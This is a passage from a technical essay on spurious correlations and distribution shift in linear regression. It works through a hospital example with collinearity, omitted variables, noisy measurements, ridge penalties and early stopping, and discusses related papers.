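In a particular sample, however, that term is almost never exactly zero. A hospital with 100 patients will get a small positive or negative weight on S, so by the strict definition its formula relies on S. Premise 2 is then true of almost every formula that anyone fits to real data, even when all five assumptions hold, and the practical question is how large the weight is. (Bombari and Mondelli's result is also specific to linear regression without a penalty: a two-layer neural network that they trained with almost no penalty still learned from the non-causal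 features.)

### How much error a limited sample adds

We can also use the formula for ŵ to calculate how much these accidental weights add to the prediction error. Given the training inputs, the covariance matrix of ŵ is σ²(ZᵀZ)⁻¹, where σ² is the variance of ε_Y, here 0.25. With n patients, ZᵀZ is roughly n times Σ_train, the covariance matrix of the training inputs.

The excess error of any weights is (ŵ − w*)ᵀ Σ_test (ŵ − w*), as the previous section showed. Its average is the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of Σ_test times the covariance matrix of ŵ. So on average

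excess error ≈ (σ²/n) tr(Σ_test Σ_train⁻¹)

For new patients under the old rule, Σ_test equals Σ_train, so Σ_train⁻¹Σ_test is the identity matrix and its trace is 2, the number of inputs. If the new rule assigns the old test counts to patients at random, Σ_test is the identity matrix and the product is Σ_train⁻¹. Its diagonal entries are both 1/(1 − ρ²), so the trace is 2/(1 − ρ²).

The cut therefore multiplies the excess error by the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − ρ²), which is about 2.8 at a correlation of 0.8 and about 50 at 0.99. The values in the table come from the approximate formula. For the higher correlation, a and b are √0.99 and the noise is smaller, so that C and S still have variance 1.

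| Correlation of C and S | Patients in training | Excess error, old rule | Excess error after the cut | Total error after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.014 | 0.264 |
| 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.00014 | 0.250 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.005 | 0.251 | 0.501 |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.00005 | 0.0025 | 0.253 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the inflation raises the total error by only about 3%, even with 100 patients. At 0.99 with 100 patients, the cut nearly doubles the total error, although every assumption holds. Unlike the failure of the test-count predictor, this one goes away with more data, because the excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

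The correlation does little damage under the old rule because the errors in the two weights offset each other. With 100 patients and a correlation of 0.99, the weight on S has a standard deviation of about 0.35, so weights of 0.65 on C and 0.35 on S would be unremarkable. These weights add only about 0.002 to the error under the old rule, because C and S are nearly equal for every patient. After the cut, they add about 0.245.

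The inflation would remain even if every patient got the old average number of tests. S would then be zero for everyone, so its weight wouldn't matter, but the weight on C would still be imprecise. The trace would be 1/(1 − ρ²), so at a correlation of 0.99 the excess would be about 25 times its value under the old rule.

These figures leave out the formula's constant because all the variables have mean zero. *Target-Aware Linear Regression Under Distribution Shift* (Hou and Zheng, 2026) gives a version that includes it. Estimating the constant adds 1 to the trace in both environments, which lowers the two ratios to about 2.2 and 34. This version also has a term for changes in the average inputs. If the new rule raised the average count by one standard deviation, this term would add another 2.8 to the trace at a correlation of 0.8, and another 50 at 0.99.

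The approximation is good even in small samples. *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares* (Mourtada, 2019) gives the exact excess error for Gaussian inputs with mean zero and no shift as σ²d/(n − d − 1), where d is now the total number of inputs. With two inputs and 100 patients, this is 0.0052, compared with the approximate 0.005. The same correction applies after the cut, so the ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) is exact for these inputs.

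A hospital that knows what the new rule will do could estimate the likely harm to its predictions in advance, because the trace doesn't involve any outcomes. *Estimation of prediction error with known covariate shift* (2022) uses the formula in this way, with the observed training inputs in place of Σ_train. In its simulations, cross-validation (repeatedly holding out part of the training data as a test) estimated the error well when the inputs didn't shift, but the formula was more accurate when they did.

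Ecologists have used field data to study the difference between correlated features and changing correlations. In *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2019) studied Maxent, a program that predicts where a species lives, using records of 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials. For each species, they trained models on up to four climate variables, chosen either at random or so that no pair had a correlation above 0.7. They tested the models on randomly held-out records and on records from a separate region.

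Leaving out highly correlated variables did not significantly change performance. Performance was worse when the correlations differed more between the training and test regions, and when the climate was less familiar. The formula would lead one to expect this, but the result supports it only loosely. Maxent penalizes complexity by default, and the climate variables weren't chosen for known effects on the animals, so sampling error may not be the main reason for the decline.

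### Whether another method could do better

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) shows that, despite the inflation, least squares is in one sense still a suitable method when the inputs are going to shift. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed outcomes most probable. For a linear formula with Gaussian noise, this is the same as least squares.

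They compare methods by their worst-case error over a range of possible true parameters, which is the minimax standard. They prove that, for large enough samples and noise of variance 1, no method can have a worst-case excess error much below tr(Σ_test Σ_train⁻¹)/n. Maximum likelihood reaches this rate, up to a constant and a logarithmic factor, using only the training data. Knowing the distribution of the test inputs would not help another method beat the rate.

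The theorem applies only if the shift is a covariate shift and the model is well specified, meaning that some choice of parameters gives the true distribution of the outcome given the inputs. It also requires some smoothness, a likelihood with a single best fit, and training inputs that contain information about every parameter. Ge and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can converge on the wrong answer when the model form is wrong. For a correctly specified linear model with no shift, Mourtada proves the sharper result that least squares has exactly the lowest possible worst-case excess error.

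The usual correction for covariate shift is to give more weight to training cases that resemble the test cases. In the hospital, old patients with a small fall in pressure and many tests are rare in the old records but common under the new rule, so they would get large weights and the fit would depend on a few people. For Gaussian features, the weights have infinite variance once the correlation reaches 0.5. Ge and colleagues find that weighting is less efficient than plain maximum likelihood when the model is well specified, and Hou and Zheng report that it doesn't improve on least squares in the settings they analyse.

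But minimax optimality matters less if the hospital knows that S doesn't affect Y, because the worst case includes true weights under which it does. The hospital can then leave S out and fit Y on C alone, which gives an excess error of about σ²/n both before and after the cut. With 100 patients and a correlation of 0.99, the excess error after the cut is about 0.0025, instead of 0.251 with both features. Without the knowledge that the causal graph supplies, least squares is close to the best anyone can do.

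Other kinds of knowledge help too. *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift* places the result of Ge and colleagues in the low-dimensional setting. For high-dimensional problems in which the true weights lie within known limits, it proves that a suitable linear transformation of the least-squares weights is minimax optimal, because the transformation adds some bias but reduces variance. Hou and Zheng use the distribution of the outcome in the test environment, which the hospital already has because the new rule doesn't change Y. Their simplest method rescales the least-squares predictions to match the known mean and variance, and works best when the noise is small compared with the signal.

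### When the two features are identical

Suppose that severity fully determines both features, with a = b = 1 and no noise in either. C and S are then the same number for every old patient, and the two equations for the weights become one:

w_C + w_S = 1

Any weights of the form (1 − t, t) satisfy it. They all give the same predictions on the old records, with an error of 0.25, so no amount of data from the old rule can distinguish them. They differ from (1, 0) by (−t, t), so their test error after the cut is 0.25 + 2t².

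| Weights on C and S | Training error | Error after the cut |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| (0, 1) | 0.25 | 2.25 |

The data don't determine which of these weights the fit returns, so often a software default does. Some programs return the weights with the smallest sum of squares, which are (0.5, 0.5). Others drop the later of two identical columns. If the table lists the test count before blood pressure, such a program returns (0, 1), and the error after the cut is nine times what it would have been with the columns reversed.

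A few exceptions in the old records are enough to break the tie. If staff had ignored severity when choosing how many tests to give a random 5% of patients, the correlation between severity and test count would have been 0.95. With 1,000 patients, the average excess error after the cut would be about 0.005.

A sample of 1,000 has about a 5 in 10²³ chance of including none of these exceptions. Mourtada proves that whenever a positive share of cases lies exactly on a line such as S = C, the worst-case excess error of every method is infinite, even without a shift. A sample that falls entirely on the line does not determine how the weight divides between the two features, and the theorem sets no limit on the size of the true weights.

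## Unmeasured causes, noisy measurements and confounders that reach the outcome

When blood pressure is recorded exactly, more patients or a few exceptions to the old rule are enough to correct a misleading weight on the test count. But hospitals leave some things out of their records and measure others badly. The test count can then carry information about the kidneys that the other records lack, so least squares gives it a weight that remains however much data is added. The coefficients and errors below are therefore calculated for unlimited training data.

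### Omitted-variable bias

Omitted-variable bias is the change in a coefficient that comes from leaving out a variable that affects the outcome and is correlated with an input. Suppose that Y = βC + γS plus independent noise, and that the hospital fits Y on S alone. We can split C into δS, its best linear prediction from S, and a remainder that is uncorrelated with S. Substituting this into the equation for Y shows that the coefficient on S is

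γ + βδ

The true effect of S is γ, and the bias is βδ. The hospital is the extreme case, in which the feature has no effect and is only a proxy for the missing cause. There, γ is 0, β is 1 and δ is 0.8, so the test-count predictor's coefficient of 0.8 is all bias.

"Bias" here means a departure from the causal effect. The coefficient of 0.8 was right for predicting kidney loss under the old rule, so an ordinary test doesn't reveal the problem. scikit-learn's *Failure of Machine Learning to infer causal effects* shows this with simulated wages for 10,000 people. A college degree adds 2.0 to the hourly wage, and ability raises both the wage and the chance of getting a degree. A regression that includes ability recovers the true coefficients and has an R² of 0.975 on held-out people. Without ability, R² is still 0.968, but the coefficient on the degree is too large. Applying the formula to the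 simulation's equations puts it at about 3.

A large bias in one coefficient doesn't always cause a large rise in error. If a lottery handed out the same number of degrees, the mean squared error of the regression that omits ability would rise from about 1.3 to 1.8. Its R² would still be about 0.96, because most of the variation in these wages comes from experience and a parent's wage, both of which the regression includes.

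### A noisy record of blood pressure

Now suppose that the hospital records blood pressure with unreliable cuffs. The recorded fall is

M = C + ε_M

where ε_M has variance 0.36 and is independent of everything else. The kidneys still respond to the true fall, so the equation for Y is still Y = C + ε_Y.

The noise raises the variance of the recorded fall to 1.36 but doesn't change any covariance. The equations for the least-squares weights are

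- For M: 1.36w_M + 0.8w_S = 1
- For S: 0.8w_M + w_S = 0.8

The equation for S gives w_S = 0.8 − 0.8w_M. Putting this into the equation for M leaves 0.72w_M = 0.36, so w_M is 0.5 and w_S is 0.4. The training error is 1.25 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.43.

Suppose two patients both have a recorded fall of 1, but one had an average number of tests and the other had two standard deviations more. The cuff could have been wrong for either, but the patient with more tests was probably more ill, so that patient's true fall was probably larger. The best estimates are 0.5 for the first patient and 1.3 for the second. M therefore blocks the path from S to Y only partly, which is why S gets some weight.

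When the hospital cuts the link, keeping the variance of S at 1, the prediction error is

Y − 0.5M − 0.4S = 0.5C − 0.5ε_M − 0.4S + ε_Y

These four terms are now independent, so their variances add up to 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.75. A predictor that uses only the recorded fall gives it a weight of 1/1.36 (about 0.74) and has an error of about 0.51 both before and after the cut. Adding the test count therefore lowers the error by about 0.08 under the old rule and raises it by about 0.24 under the new one.

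*Causal Dantzig* (Rothenhäusler, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2017) points out that noise in an input shrinks its coefficient, but the smaller coefficient is by definition the best one for linear prediction from the noisy input. The paper concludes that this shrinkage can be ignored for prediction but not for working out what an intervention would do. But the hospital's new rule is an intervention, so the shrinkage can also cause problems in a prediction task.

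### How the weight grows with the noise

Let τ² be the variance of the measurement noise and ρ the correlation between C and S. The equation for S becomes w_S = ρ(1 − w_M), and solving the pair gives

w_M = (1 − ρ²) / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

w_S = ρτ² / (1 − ρ² + τ²)

If one unit of C changed Y by β instead of 1, both weights would be β times as large. The expression for w_M matches the one *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (Jerzak and Jessee, 2025) gives for a regression with a noisy input and other covariates. The numerator of w_M, 1 − ρ², is the variance in C that S can't predict.

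The weight on S is zero when C is measured without noise and approaches the correlation ρ as the noise grows. Leaving C out of the data is therefore the limiting case of measuring it with more and more noise. The table uses ρ = 0.8.

| Noise variance in recorded C | Weight on recorded C | Weight on S | Error before the cut | Error after | Recorded C alone, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
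| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 1.21 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 1.66 | 1.05 |
| C not recorded | none | 0.80 | 0.61 | 1.89 | 1.25 |

In every row, the cut raises the error by 2w_S², the same doubled square that applies to shuffling a column.

Small amounts of noise matter more when the features are highly correlated, because C then has very little independent variation compared with the noise. Noise of variance 0.02 gives S a weight of only 0.04 at a correlation of 0.8, but about 0.50 at a correlation of 0.99. A hospital with quite accurate cuffs could still end up with a formula that weights blood pressure and the test count almost equally.

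Jerzak and Jessee study political science, where researchers infer ideology or the level of democracy from several indicators and then use the score as an input. The researchers usually rescale the score to have a variance of 1. This changes the score's own coefficient but not the coefficients on the other features, so it wouldn't help the hospital.

The method of composition, a popular way to handle the noise, can increase bias. The analyst draws many plausible values of the true variable for each case, fits a regression to each set of draws, and combines the results. Jerzak and Jessee show that researchers commonly make these draws without using the outcome, and that the draws add variation of their own. This shrinks the coefficient on the noisy variable further and can increase the bias in coefficients on correlated features. If the draws added another 0.36 of variance to the recorded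 fall, the weight on the test count would rise from 0.40 to 0.53.

These formulas assume that the noise is unrelated to the patient. If the cuffs read too low in the sickest patients, the noise would depend on U, and the weights would need a separate calculation.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* includes a simulation, with the same causal graph as the hospital example, of a reward model that predicts how highly people will rate a language model's answers. A hidden variable, user engagement, affects both the quality and the length of an answer, but people's preferences depend only on quality. Given length and a noisy measure of quality, least squares puts a weight of about 0.53 on length. The paper attributes this weight to the common cause, but the common cause is not enough by itself, because the weight would be zero if quality were measured exactly.

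### When severity also harms the kidneys directly

So far, severity has affected the kidneys only by lowering blood pressure. Severe infections might also damage them in other ways, for example through inflammation. Suppose that

Y = C + U + ε_Y

and that the hospital again records C exactly. The best prediction of Y is now C plus the best prediction of U. Since C and S are equally good indicators of severity, each gets the same weight k in predicting U. At the minimum, k(1 + 0.8) = √0.8, so k is about 0.50. Adding this to the true effects of 1 and 0 gives coefficients of about 1.50 on C and 0.50 on S.

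The two features leave about 0.11 of the variance of U unexplained, so the training error is 0.25 + 0.11 = 0.36. Cutting the link from U to S raises the error to about 0.85. A predictor that uses only C has a coefficient of 1 + √0.8 ≈ 1.89 and an error of 0.45 both before and after the cut. More accurate blood pressure cuffs wouldn't help, because the blood pressure measurements already have no noise. The weight on S is proportional to the direct effect of severity (U) on the outcome, so doubling that effect would double the weight.

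The coefficient on blood pressure is also wrong if we read it as a causal effect. One more unit of C reduces kidney function by 1 unit, but the C-only predictor gives C a weight of 1.89 because a large fall in pressure is also a sign of severe infection. *Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* also distinguishes the coefficient in the outcome's equation from the regression coefficient.

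*Deconfounding and Causal Regularization for Stability and External Validity* (2020) also finds that the bias becomes small when there are many features and the hidden variable affects many of them. Suppose the hospital records 99 features like the test count, each driven by severity with its own noise. Together with blood pressure, they determine severity almost exactly, and least squares spreads the bias across so many coefficients that each is off by only about 0.011. Cutting the link from severity to one of these features then barely raises the error. Cutting all 99 links would still raise it from about 0.25 to 1.24, because most of the information about severity would disappear.

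Adding a proxy for a hidden cause can also distort the coefficient on a recorded cause that has no confounder. In the main example of *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (Zuo and Wang, 2026), the outcome is the sum of two independent causes plus noise. The analyst records one cause and a proxy that equals the hidden cause minus the recorded one, plus noise. All the causes and noise terms have variance 1. Regressing the outcome on the recorded cause alone gives the true coefficient of 1. Adding the proxy changes that coefficient to 1.5 and gives the proxy a coefficient of 0.5. The proxy plus the recorded cause equals the hidden cause plus noise, so the regression uses half of that sum to estimate the hidden cause.

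### Cutting the link to blood pressure as well

Suppose the hospital also starts a treatment that controls blood pressure. The falls in pressure have the same distribution as before but no longer depend on severity. U now affects neither feature, but it still affects Y directly.

| Predictor | Training | Link to S cut | Links to S and C cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.50C + 0.50S | 0.36 | 0.85 | 1.74 |
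| 1.89C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 2.05 |
| C, the true causal coefficient | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

The new testing rule did not affect the C-only predictor, but this predictor now has the largest error of the three. Dropping the non-causal feature had moved more of the bias onto blood pressure, which made the predictor more vulnerable to a change there. The true causal coefficient gives the lowest error once both links are gone, but it predicts much worse while blood pressure still indicates severity.

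The best coefficient therefore depends on what the hospital changes. *Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (2022) gives the rule that linear predictions should use causal coefficients for the inputs that someone has set and least-squares coefficients for the others. If the hospital changes only its testing rule, the weights should be 0 on S and 1.89 on C. If it also controls blood pressure, the weight on C should be 1.

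The paper's simulations compared least squares with estimated causal coefficients in 100 randomly generated systems, with one input set to either one or five standard deviations. The error of least squares grew faster with the size of the intervention, and at five standard deviations it exceeded the error of the causal coefficients in most systems. The reason is visible in the hospital's model, where the C-only predictor's error depends on the size of the intervention. If treatment set every patient's fall in pressure to c, that error would be 1.25 + 0.8c², which is 2.05 at c = 1 and 21.25 at c = 5. The causal coefficient would have an error of 1.25 at either value.

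Causal coefficients don't protect against every change. *Anchor regression* (2018) shows this with an example where the distribution of the hidden confounder itself shifts. Suppose the hospital starts receiving patients whose average severity is two standard deviations higher, while all the links stay the same. A prediction based on the causal coefficient leaves out the extra direct damage, so its error rises from 1.25 to 5.25. The C-only predictor captures most of that damage through the larger falls in pressure, so its error rises only from 0.45 to 0.61.

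### Why these cuts are concept shifts

The equation for Y is the same before and after each of these cuts. All the same, the distribution of the outcome given the recorded inputs changes. For a patient with a recorded fall in pressure of 1 and a test count of 2, the expected kidney losses are:

| What the hospital records | Under the old rule | After the link to S is cut |
|---|---|---|
| S only | 1.60 | 0 |
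| Noisy C, and S | 1.30 | 0.74 |
| Exact C, and S, with U also affecting Y | 2.49 | 1.89 |
| Exact C, and S, with U affecting Y only through C | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Only the last row describes a covariate shift. Zuo and Wang explain the general mechanism with an identity. Let X be the recorded inputs and H an unrecorded cause of the outcome. Then

P(Y | X) = ∫ P(Y | X, H) P(H | X) dH

The first factor in the integral comes from the equation for Y, and the cut doesn't affect it. The second is the distribution of the missing cause, H, given the records, and the cut does change it. H is the true fall in pressure when the cuffs are noisy, and severity when severity harms the kidneys directly. Zuo and Wang use the identity to show that even the relationship between an outcome and its recorded causes can vary between environments when other causes are missing. Rothenhäusler and colleagues likewise note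 that hidden confounding can make the distribution of the outcome given its direct causes unstable.

Reweighting the old patients can't fix these formulas, because the old data lack information about how Y depends on the inputs under the new rule. With noisy cuffs, the expected loss under the old rule was exactly 0.5M + 0.4S for every combination of recorded pressure and test count, so any reweighting would give the same coefficients.

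The confounder shift that Butler and colleagues describe can also cause a concept shift, without cutting any links. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulated several environments, each with a different average value of a hidden cause of both the input and the outcome. The outcome increased with the recorded input within each environment, but a linear regression on the pooled data gave the input a negative slope. The omitted-variable bias was large enough to reverse the coefficient's sign. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined.

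### Two published simulations

Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Desiderata for Representation Learning*, simulate two "core" features and three spurious ones. In training, each feature has a variance of 1 and each pair has a covariance of 0.95. In the test data, the covariance falls to 0.05, but the variance also falls, to 0.10, so the correlation only drops from 0.95 to 0.5. They then add noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 to the core features and 0.3 to the spurious ones, which lowers the correlation between a core feature and a spurious one to about 0.84 in training and 0.22 in the test data.

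The outcome is a weighted sum of the two core features plus noise of variance 1, with weights drawn at random between 0 and 10. Wang and Jordan compared linear regression with their own method, CAUSAL-REP, which estimates the common cause and then searches for features that are necessary and sufficient causes of the outcome. They also fitted an "oracle" regression using only the core features. On the test data, CAUSAL-REP had a higher R² than linear regression, close to the oracle's.

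This resembles the hospital with noisy cuffs, except that the printed equations compute the outcome from the core features after adding the noise. The noise is then part of the cause, so the analyst has exact values of the cause, and linear regression gives the spurious features no weight in large samples. Its weights would also be the best possible ones for the test data, so CAUSAL-REP could not beat it with enough training data.

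Suppose instead that the outcome depends on the core features before noise is added. Linear regression then relies on the spurious features too. If both true weights are 5, the middle of their range, regression gives a weight of about 2.3 to each core feature and 1.7 to each spurious one. But it would still beat the oracle on the test data, with an R² of about 0.45 against 0.07, because the spurious features in that data are still somewhat correlated with the core ones, and the noise in the core features is larger than their remaining signal.

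In the later, published version, Wang and Jordan say that the test data reverse the relationship between the spurious features and the outcome, but the printed covariances are still positive. The reported advantage over linear regression may come from a very small sample or from code that differs from the printed design, so this simulation is weak evidence that a common cause makes least squares fail.

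The first demonstration in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* has a clearer mechanism. It uses two independent hidden variables, which we can call A and Z:

- Causal feature = A + noise
- Spurious feature = sZ + noise
- Y = 2A + Z + noise

The sign s is +1 in training and −1 in the test. The two features have no common cause and are independent, so premise 1 is false. The spurious feature is useful in training because it is a proxy for Z, an unrecorded cause of the outcome.

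*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* gives no noise variances, but we can work out what its 18-fold rise in error requires. If all three noise terms have variance v, the weights are 2/(1 + v) on the causal feature and 1/(1 + v) on the spurious one. The training error is v + 5v/(1 + v), and reversing the sign adds 4/(1 + v). The ratio of test to training error is therefore

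1 + 4 / (v² + 6v)

| Standard deviation of each noise term | Training error | Test error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 5.50 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 4.45 | 3.6 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 4.08 | 17.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 4.02 | 67.6 |

When a paper doesn't give the standard deviation of the noise, one might assume it is 1, which produces a ratio of test error to training error of 1.6. A ratio of 18 requires a standard deviation of about 0.2. At that noise level, cutting the link instead of reversing it would give a test error of about 2.16 and a ratio of about 9. As with the test-count predictor, a large ratio mostly reflects a small training error.

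The paper presents the demonstration as support for a theorem that a trained model uses spurious features whenever the training data contain spurious correlations. That claim is too strong, because a regression trained at a hospital with exact blood pressure readings gives the test count no weight, even though the count is correlated with kidney loss.

The paper also fits a "causal" predictor whose error rises by a factor of only 1.06, but this predictor has Z as an input and the ordinary regression does not. When the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, a predictor that used only the causal feature would have an error of about 1.19 in both environments. That is about five times the ordinary regression's training error, but less than a third of its error after the sign reverses.

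## How penalties, early stopping and the wrong model form shift weight to the non-causal feature

When the cuff readings are noisy, or when severity harms the kidneys directly, the test count improves the prediction, so least squares uses it. If the hospital instead records blood pressure exactly and severity harms the kidneys only through blood pressure, the count adds no information, and plain least squares gives it no weight. But many analysts penalize large coefficients, stop the fitting early, or fit a straight line to a curved relationship. Each of these can put weight on the count, even with unlimited data.

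### Ridge regression

Ridge regression chooses the coefficients that minimize the mean squared error plus a penalty, which is a number λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. Analysts use it mainly because it makes coefficients less erratic in small samples. In the equations for the weights, it adds λ to the variance of each feature:

- For C: (1 + λ)w_C + 0.8w_S = 1
- For S: 0.8w_C + (1 + λ)w_S = 0.8

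Take λ = 0.2. Multiplying the equation for S by 1.2 and subtracting 0.8 times the equation for C leaves 0.8w_S = 0.16, so w_S is 0.2 and w_C is 0.7. These weights differ from the true ones, (1, 0), by (−0.3, 0.2). By the formula for excess error, the training error is

0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.06 = 0.284

Once the hospital deals out the old test counts at random, the last term disappears and the error is 0.38.

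Because the penalty squares the weights, it is smaller when a weight is split between two features than when it is all on one. The weights (1, 0) have a sum of squares of 1, while (0.5, 0.5) have a sum of squares of 0.5 and give similar predictions as long as C and S rise and fall together. If the hospital applied the same penalty to blood pressure alone, the weight on C would be 0.83 and the error 0.278, both before and after the cut. Adding the test count therefore makes the predictions slightly worse even on the training data. Ridge regression still gives it weight because doing so lowers the penalty from 0.139 to 0.106.

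A penalty has the same effect on these equations as measurement noise of variance λ in both features. Penalizing only C gives weights of 0.64 on C and 0.29 on S, the same as cuffs with a noise variance of 0.2 would produce. Penalizing only S gives weights of 1 and 0, so the reliance on S comes from the penalty on C.

The weight on the test count, S, therefore depends on its units. Suppose the analyst leaves the count in raw units with a standard deviation of 10, while C has a standard deviation of 1. A tiny coefficient on the raw count then has a large effect on the prediction and adds almost nothing to the penalty. The weight on S, converted back to standard deviations, rises from 0.2 to 0.28. If the analyst records the count in units that give it a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight falls to less than 0.01.

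*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) describes a case in which a penalty helps. It concerns probes, which are regressions that predict some quantity from a neural network's internal activations. Some directions in the activations vary very little but covary somewhat with the target, perhaps only by chance. Regression without a penalty can give these directions large weights, and ridge regression shrinks those weights. Whether a penalty increases or decreases reliance on the non-causal feature therefore depends partly on how much that feature varies.

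For the hospital's standardized features, the weight on S at any penalty is

w_S = λρ / ((1 + λ)² − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between C and S. It rises until λ reaches √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.6 here, and then falls because a heavy penalty shrinks every weight.

| Penalty λ | Weight on C | Weight on S | Error before the cut | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
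| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.19 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

### Stopping gradient descent early

Gradient descent usually starts with weights at or near zero and changes them in small steps that each reduce the error. With enough steps it reaches the least-squares solution. Analysts often stop sooner, to save time or because stopping early, like a penalty, can reduce the effect of chance patterns in the data.

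We can write the true weights as the sum of a shared part and a difference part:

(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

The shared part gives both features the same weight, and the difference part moves weight from S to C. If each step follows the slope of half the mean squared error, the covariance matrix of the inputs determines how fast the weights approach each part. The matrix multiplies (1, 1) by 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 and (1, −1) by 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, so gradient descent learns the shared part nine times faster. Patients whose blood pressure and test count agree are enough to show that high values of both go with heavy kidney loss. Finding out which of the two matters requires patients in whom they disagree, and the old testing rule produced few of those.

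Let t be the step size times the number of steps. For small steps, the remaining error in the shared part shrinks as e^(−1.8t) and the remaining error in the difference part as e^(−0.2t). Adding the two parts gives

w_C = 1 − ½(e^(−0.2t) + e^(−1.8t))

w_S = ½(e^(−0.2t) − e^(−1.8t))

| t | Weight on C | Weight on S | Error before the cut | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
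| 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 1.37 | 0.58 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 20 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The weight on S peaks at about 0.34 and then declines. By t = 5 the training error is within 0.014 of its minimum, so an analyst watching it might well stop training there, but the error after the cut is still 0.07 too high.

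At a correlation of 0.99, the two speeds are 1.99 and 0.01. The weight on S peaks at 0.48 and falls to 0.05 at about t = 230, compared with t = 11.5 at a correlation of 0.8. At perfect correlation the slower speed is zero, so the weight on S rises towards ½ and never falls, and the error after the cut settles at 0.75.

*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) proves that the average squared distance from the true coefficients is at most 1.69 times as large with early stopping at time t = 1/λ as with ridge regression at penalty λ. If the hospital assigns the old counts at random, this squared distance equals the excess error after the cut. For λ = 0.2, the matching time is t = 5, and the weight on S is 0.18 with early stopping and 0.20 with ridge regression.

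Early stopping can also reduce reliance on an unwanted feature. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) derives the same rise and fall with the roles reversed: the unwanted feature has a real coefficient, and the core features temporarily take some of its weight. Stopping when the core features' weights peak leaves the model less dependent on the unwanted feature. When the correlation is close to 1, stopping there leaves only a few percent of the excess loss.

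### Reliance with many features

Bombari and Mondelli extend the ridge calculation to d causal features, d non-causal features and a limited number, n, of training cases. Their measure of reliance, called K here, is again the covariance between a case's outcome and the prediction after swapping in another case's causal features. In the hospital example, a penalty of 0.2 raises K from 0 to 0.16.

They relate K to the error after a cut. If the prediction and the outcome both have mean 0 and variance 1, the mean squared error when causal and non-causal features are independent is at least

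2 − 2√(1 − K²)

The proof considers a prediction made from one case's causal features and another case's non-causal features. The two cases' outcomes are independent, so the prediction can't correlate strongly with both. The bound can be very loose. After this rescaling, for example, the test-count predictor has a K of 0.72, which gives a bound of 0.60, but its actual error is 2.

Their Theorem 1 gives the value of K for ridge regression. It assumes Gaussian inputs, a number of cases proportional to d, and a covariance matrix Σ whose eigenvalues are bounded and stay away from zero. For large d, K is then very likely to be close to

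w*ᵀ Σ (Σ + τI)⁻¹ P Σ w*

Here w* is the list of true weights, I is the identity matrix, and P keeps the non-causal entries of a list and sets the others to zero. The number τ is the positive solution of

1 − λ/τ = (1/n) tr((Σ + τI)⁻¹ Σ)

In the formula, (Σ + τI)⁻¹Σw* is the list of weights that ridge regression would produce with unlimited data and a penalty of τ. The rest of the formula multiplies the non-causal weights in that list by the covariances of their features with the outcome. A limited sample therefore produces the same reliance on non-causal features as unlimited data with a larger penalty. For example, if the hospital had 400 pairs of features like C and S and 2,000 patients, a penalty of 0.144 would have the same effect as a penalty of 0.2 with unlimited data, and K would again be 0.16.

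Bombari and Mondelli then derive three upper limits on K. One is the size of the covariance between the causal and non-causal features, since without that covariance there is nothing to exploit. Another is proportional to 1/τ, because a very large penalty shrinks the whole prediction. The remaining limit explains what happens at small penalties. It is

τ × √(Var(Y) − σ²) × (L − s) / (s√c)

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcome, L is the largest eigenvalue of the non-causal features' covariance matrix, and c is the smallest eigenvalue of the causal features' matrix. The number s is the smallest eigenvalue of the Schur complement, Σ_SS − Σ_SC Σ_CC⁻¹ Σ_CS, which for Gaussian features is the covariance of the non-causal features once the causal ones are known. In the hospital s is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36, and at τ = 0.2 the limit is 0.36, a little over twice the actual K.

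A small s means that the causal features nearly determine the non-causal ones. A large L means that the non-causal features have a dominant direction, a pattern in which they vary a lot together. A ridge penalty matters less along such a direction, for the same reason that it matters less for a test count with a standard deviation of 10. Bombari and Mondelli suggest that this makes some non-causal features "simple". Image backgrounds are an example, because the pixels in a large blue area vary together from one photograph to the next.

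### Why the best penalty still adds reliance

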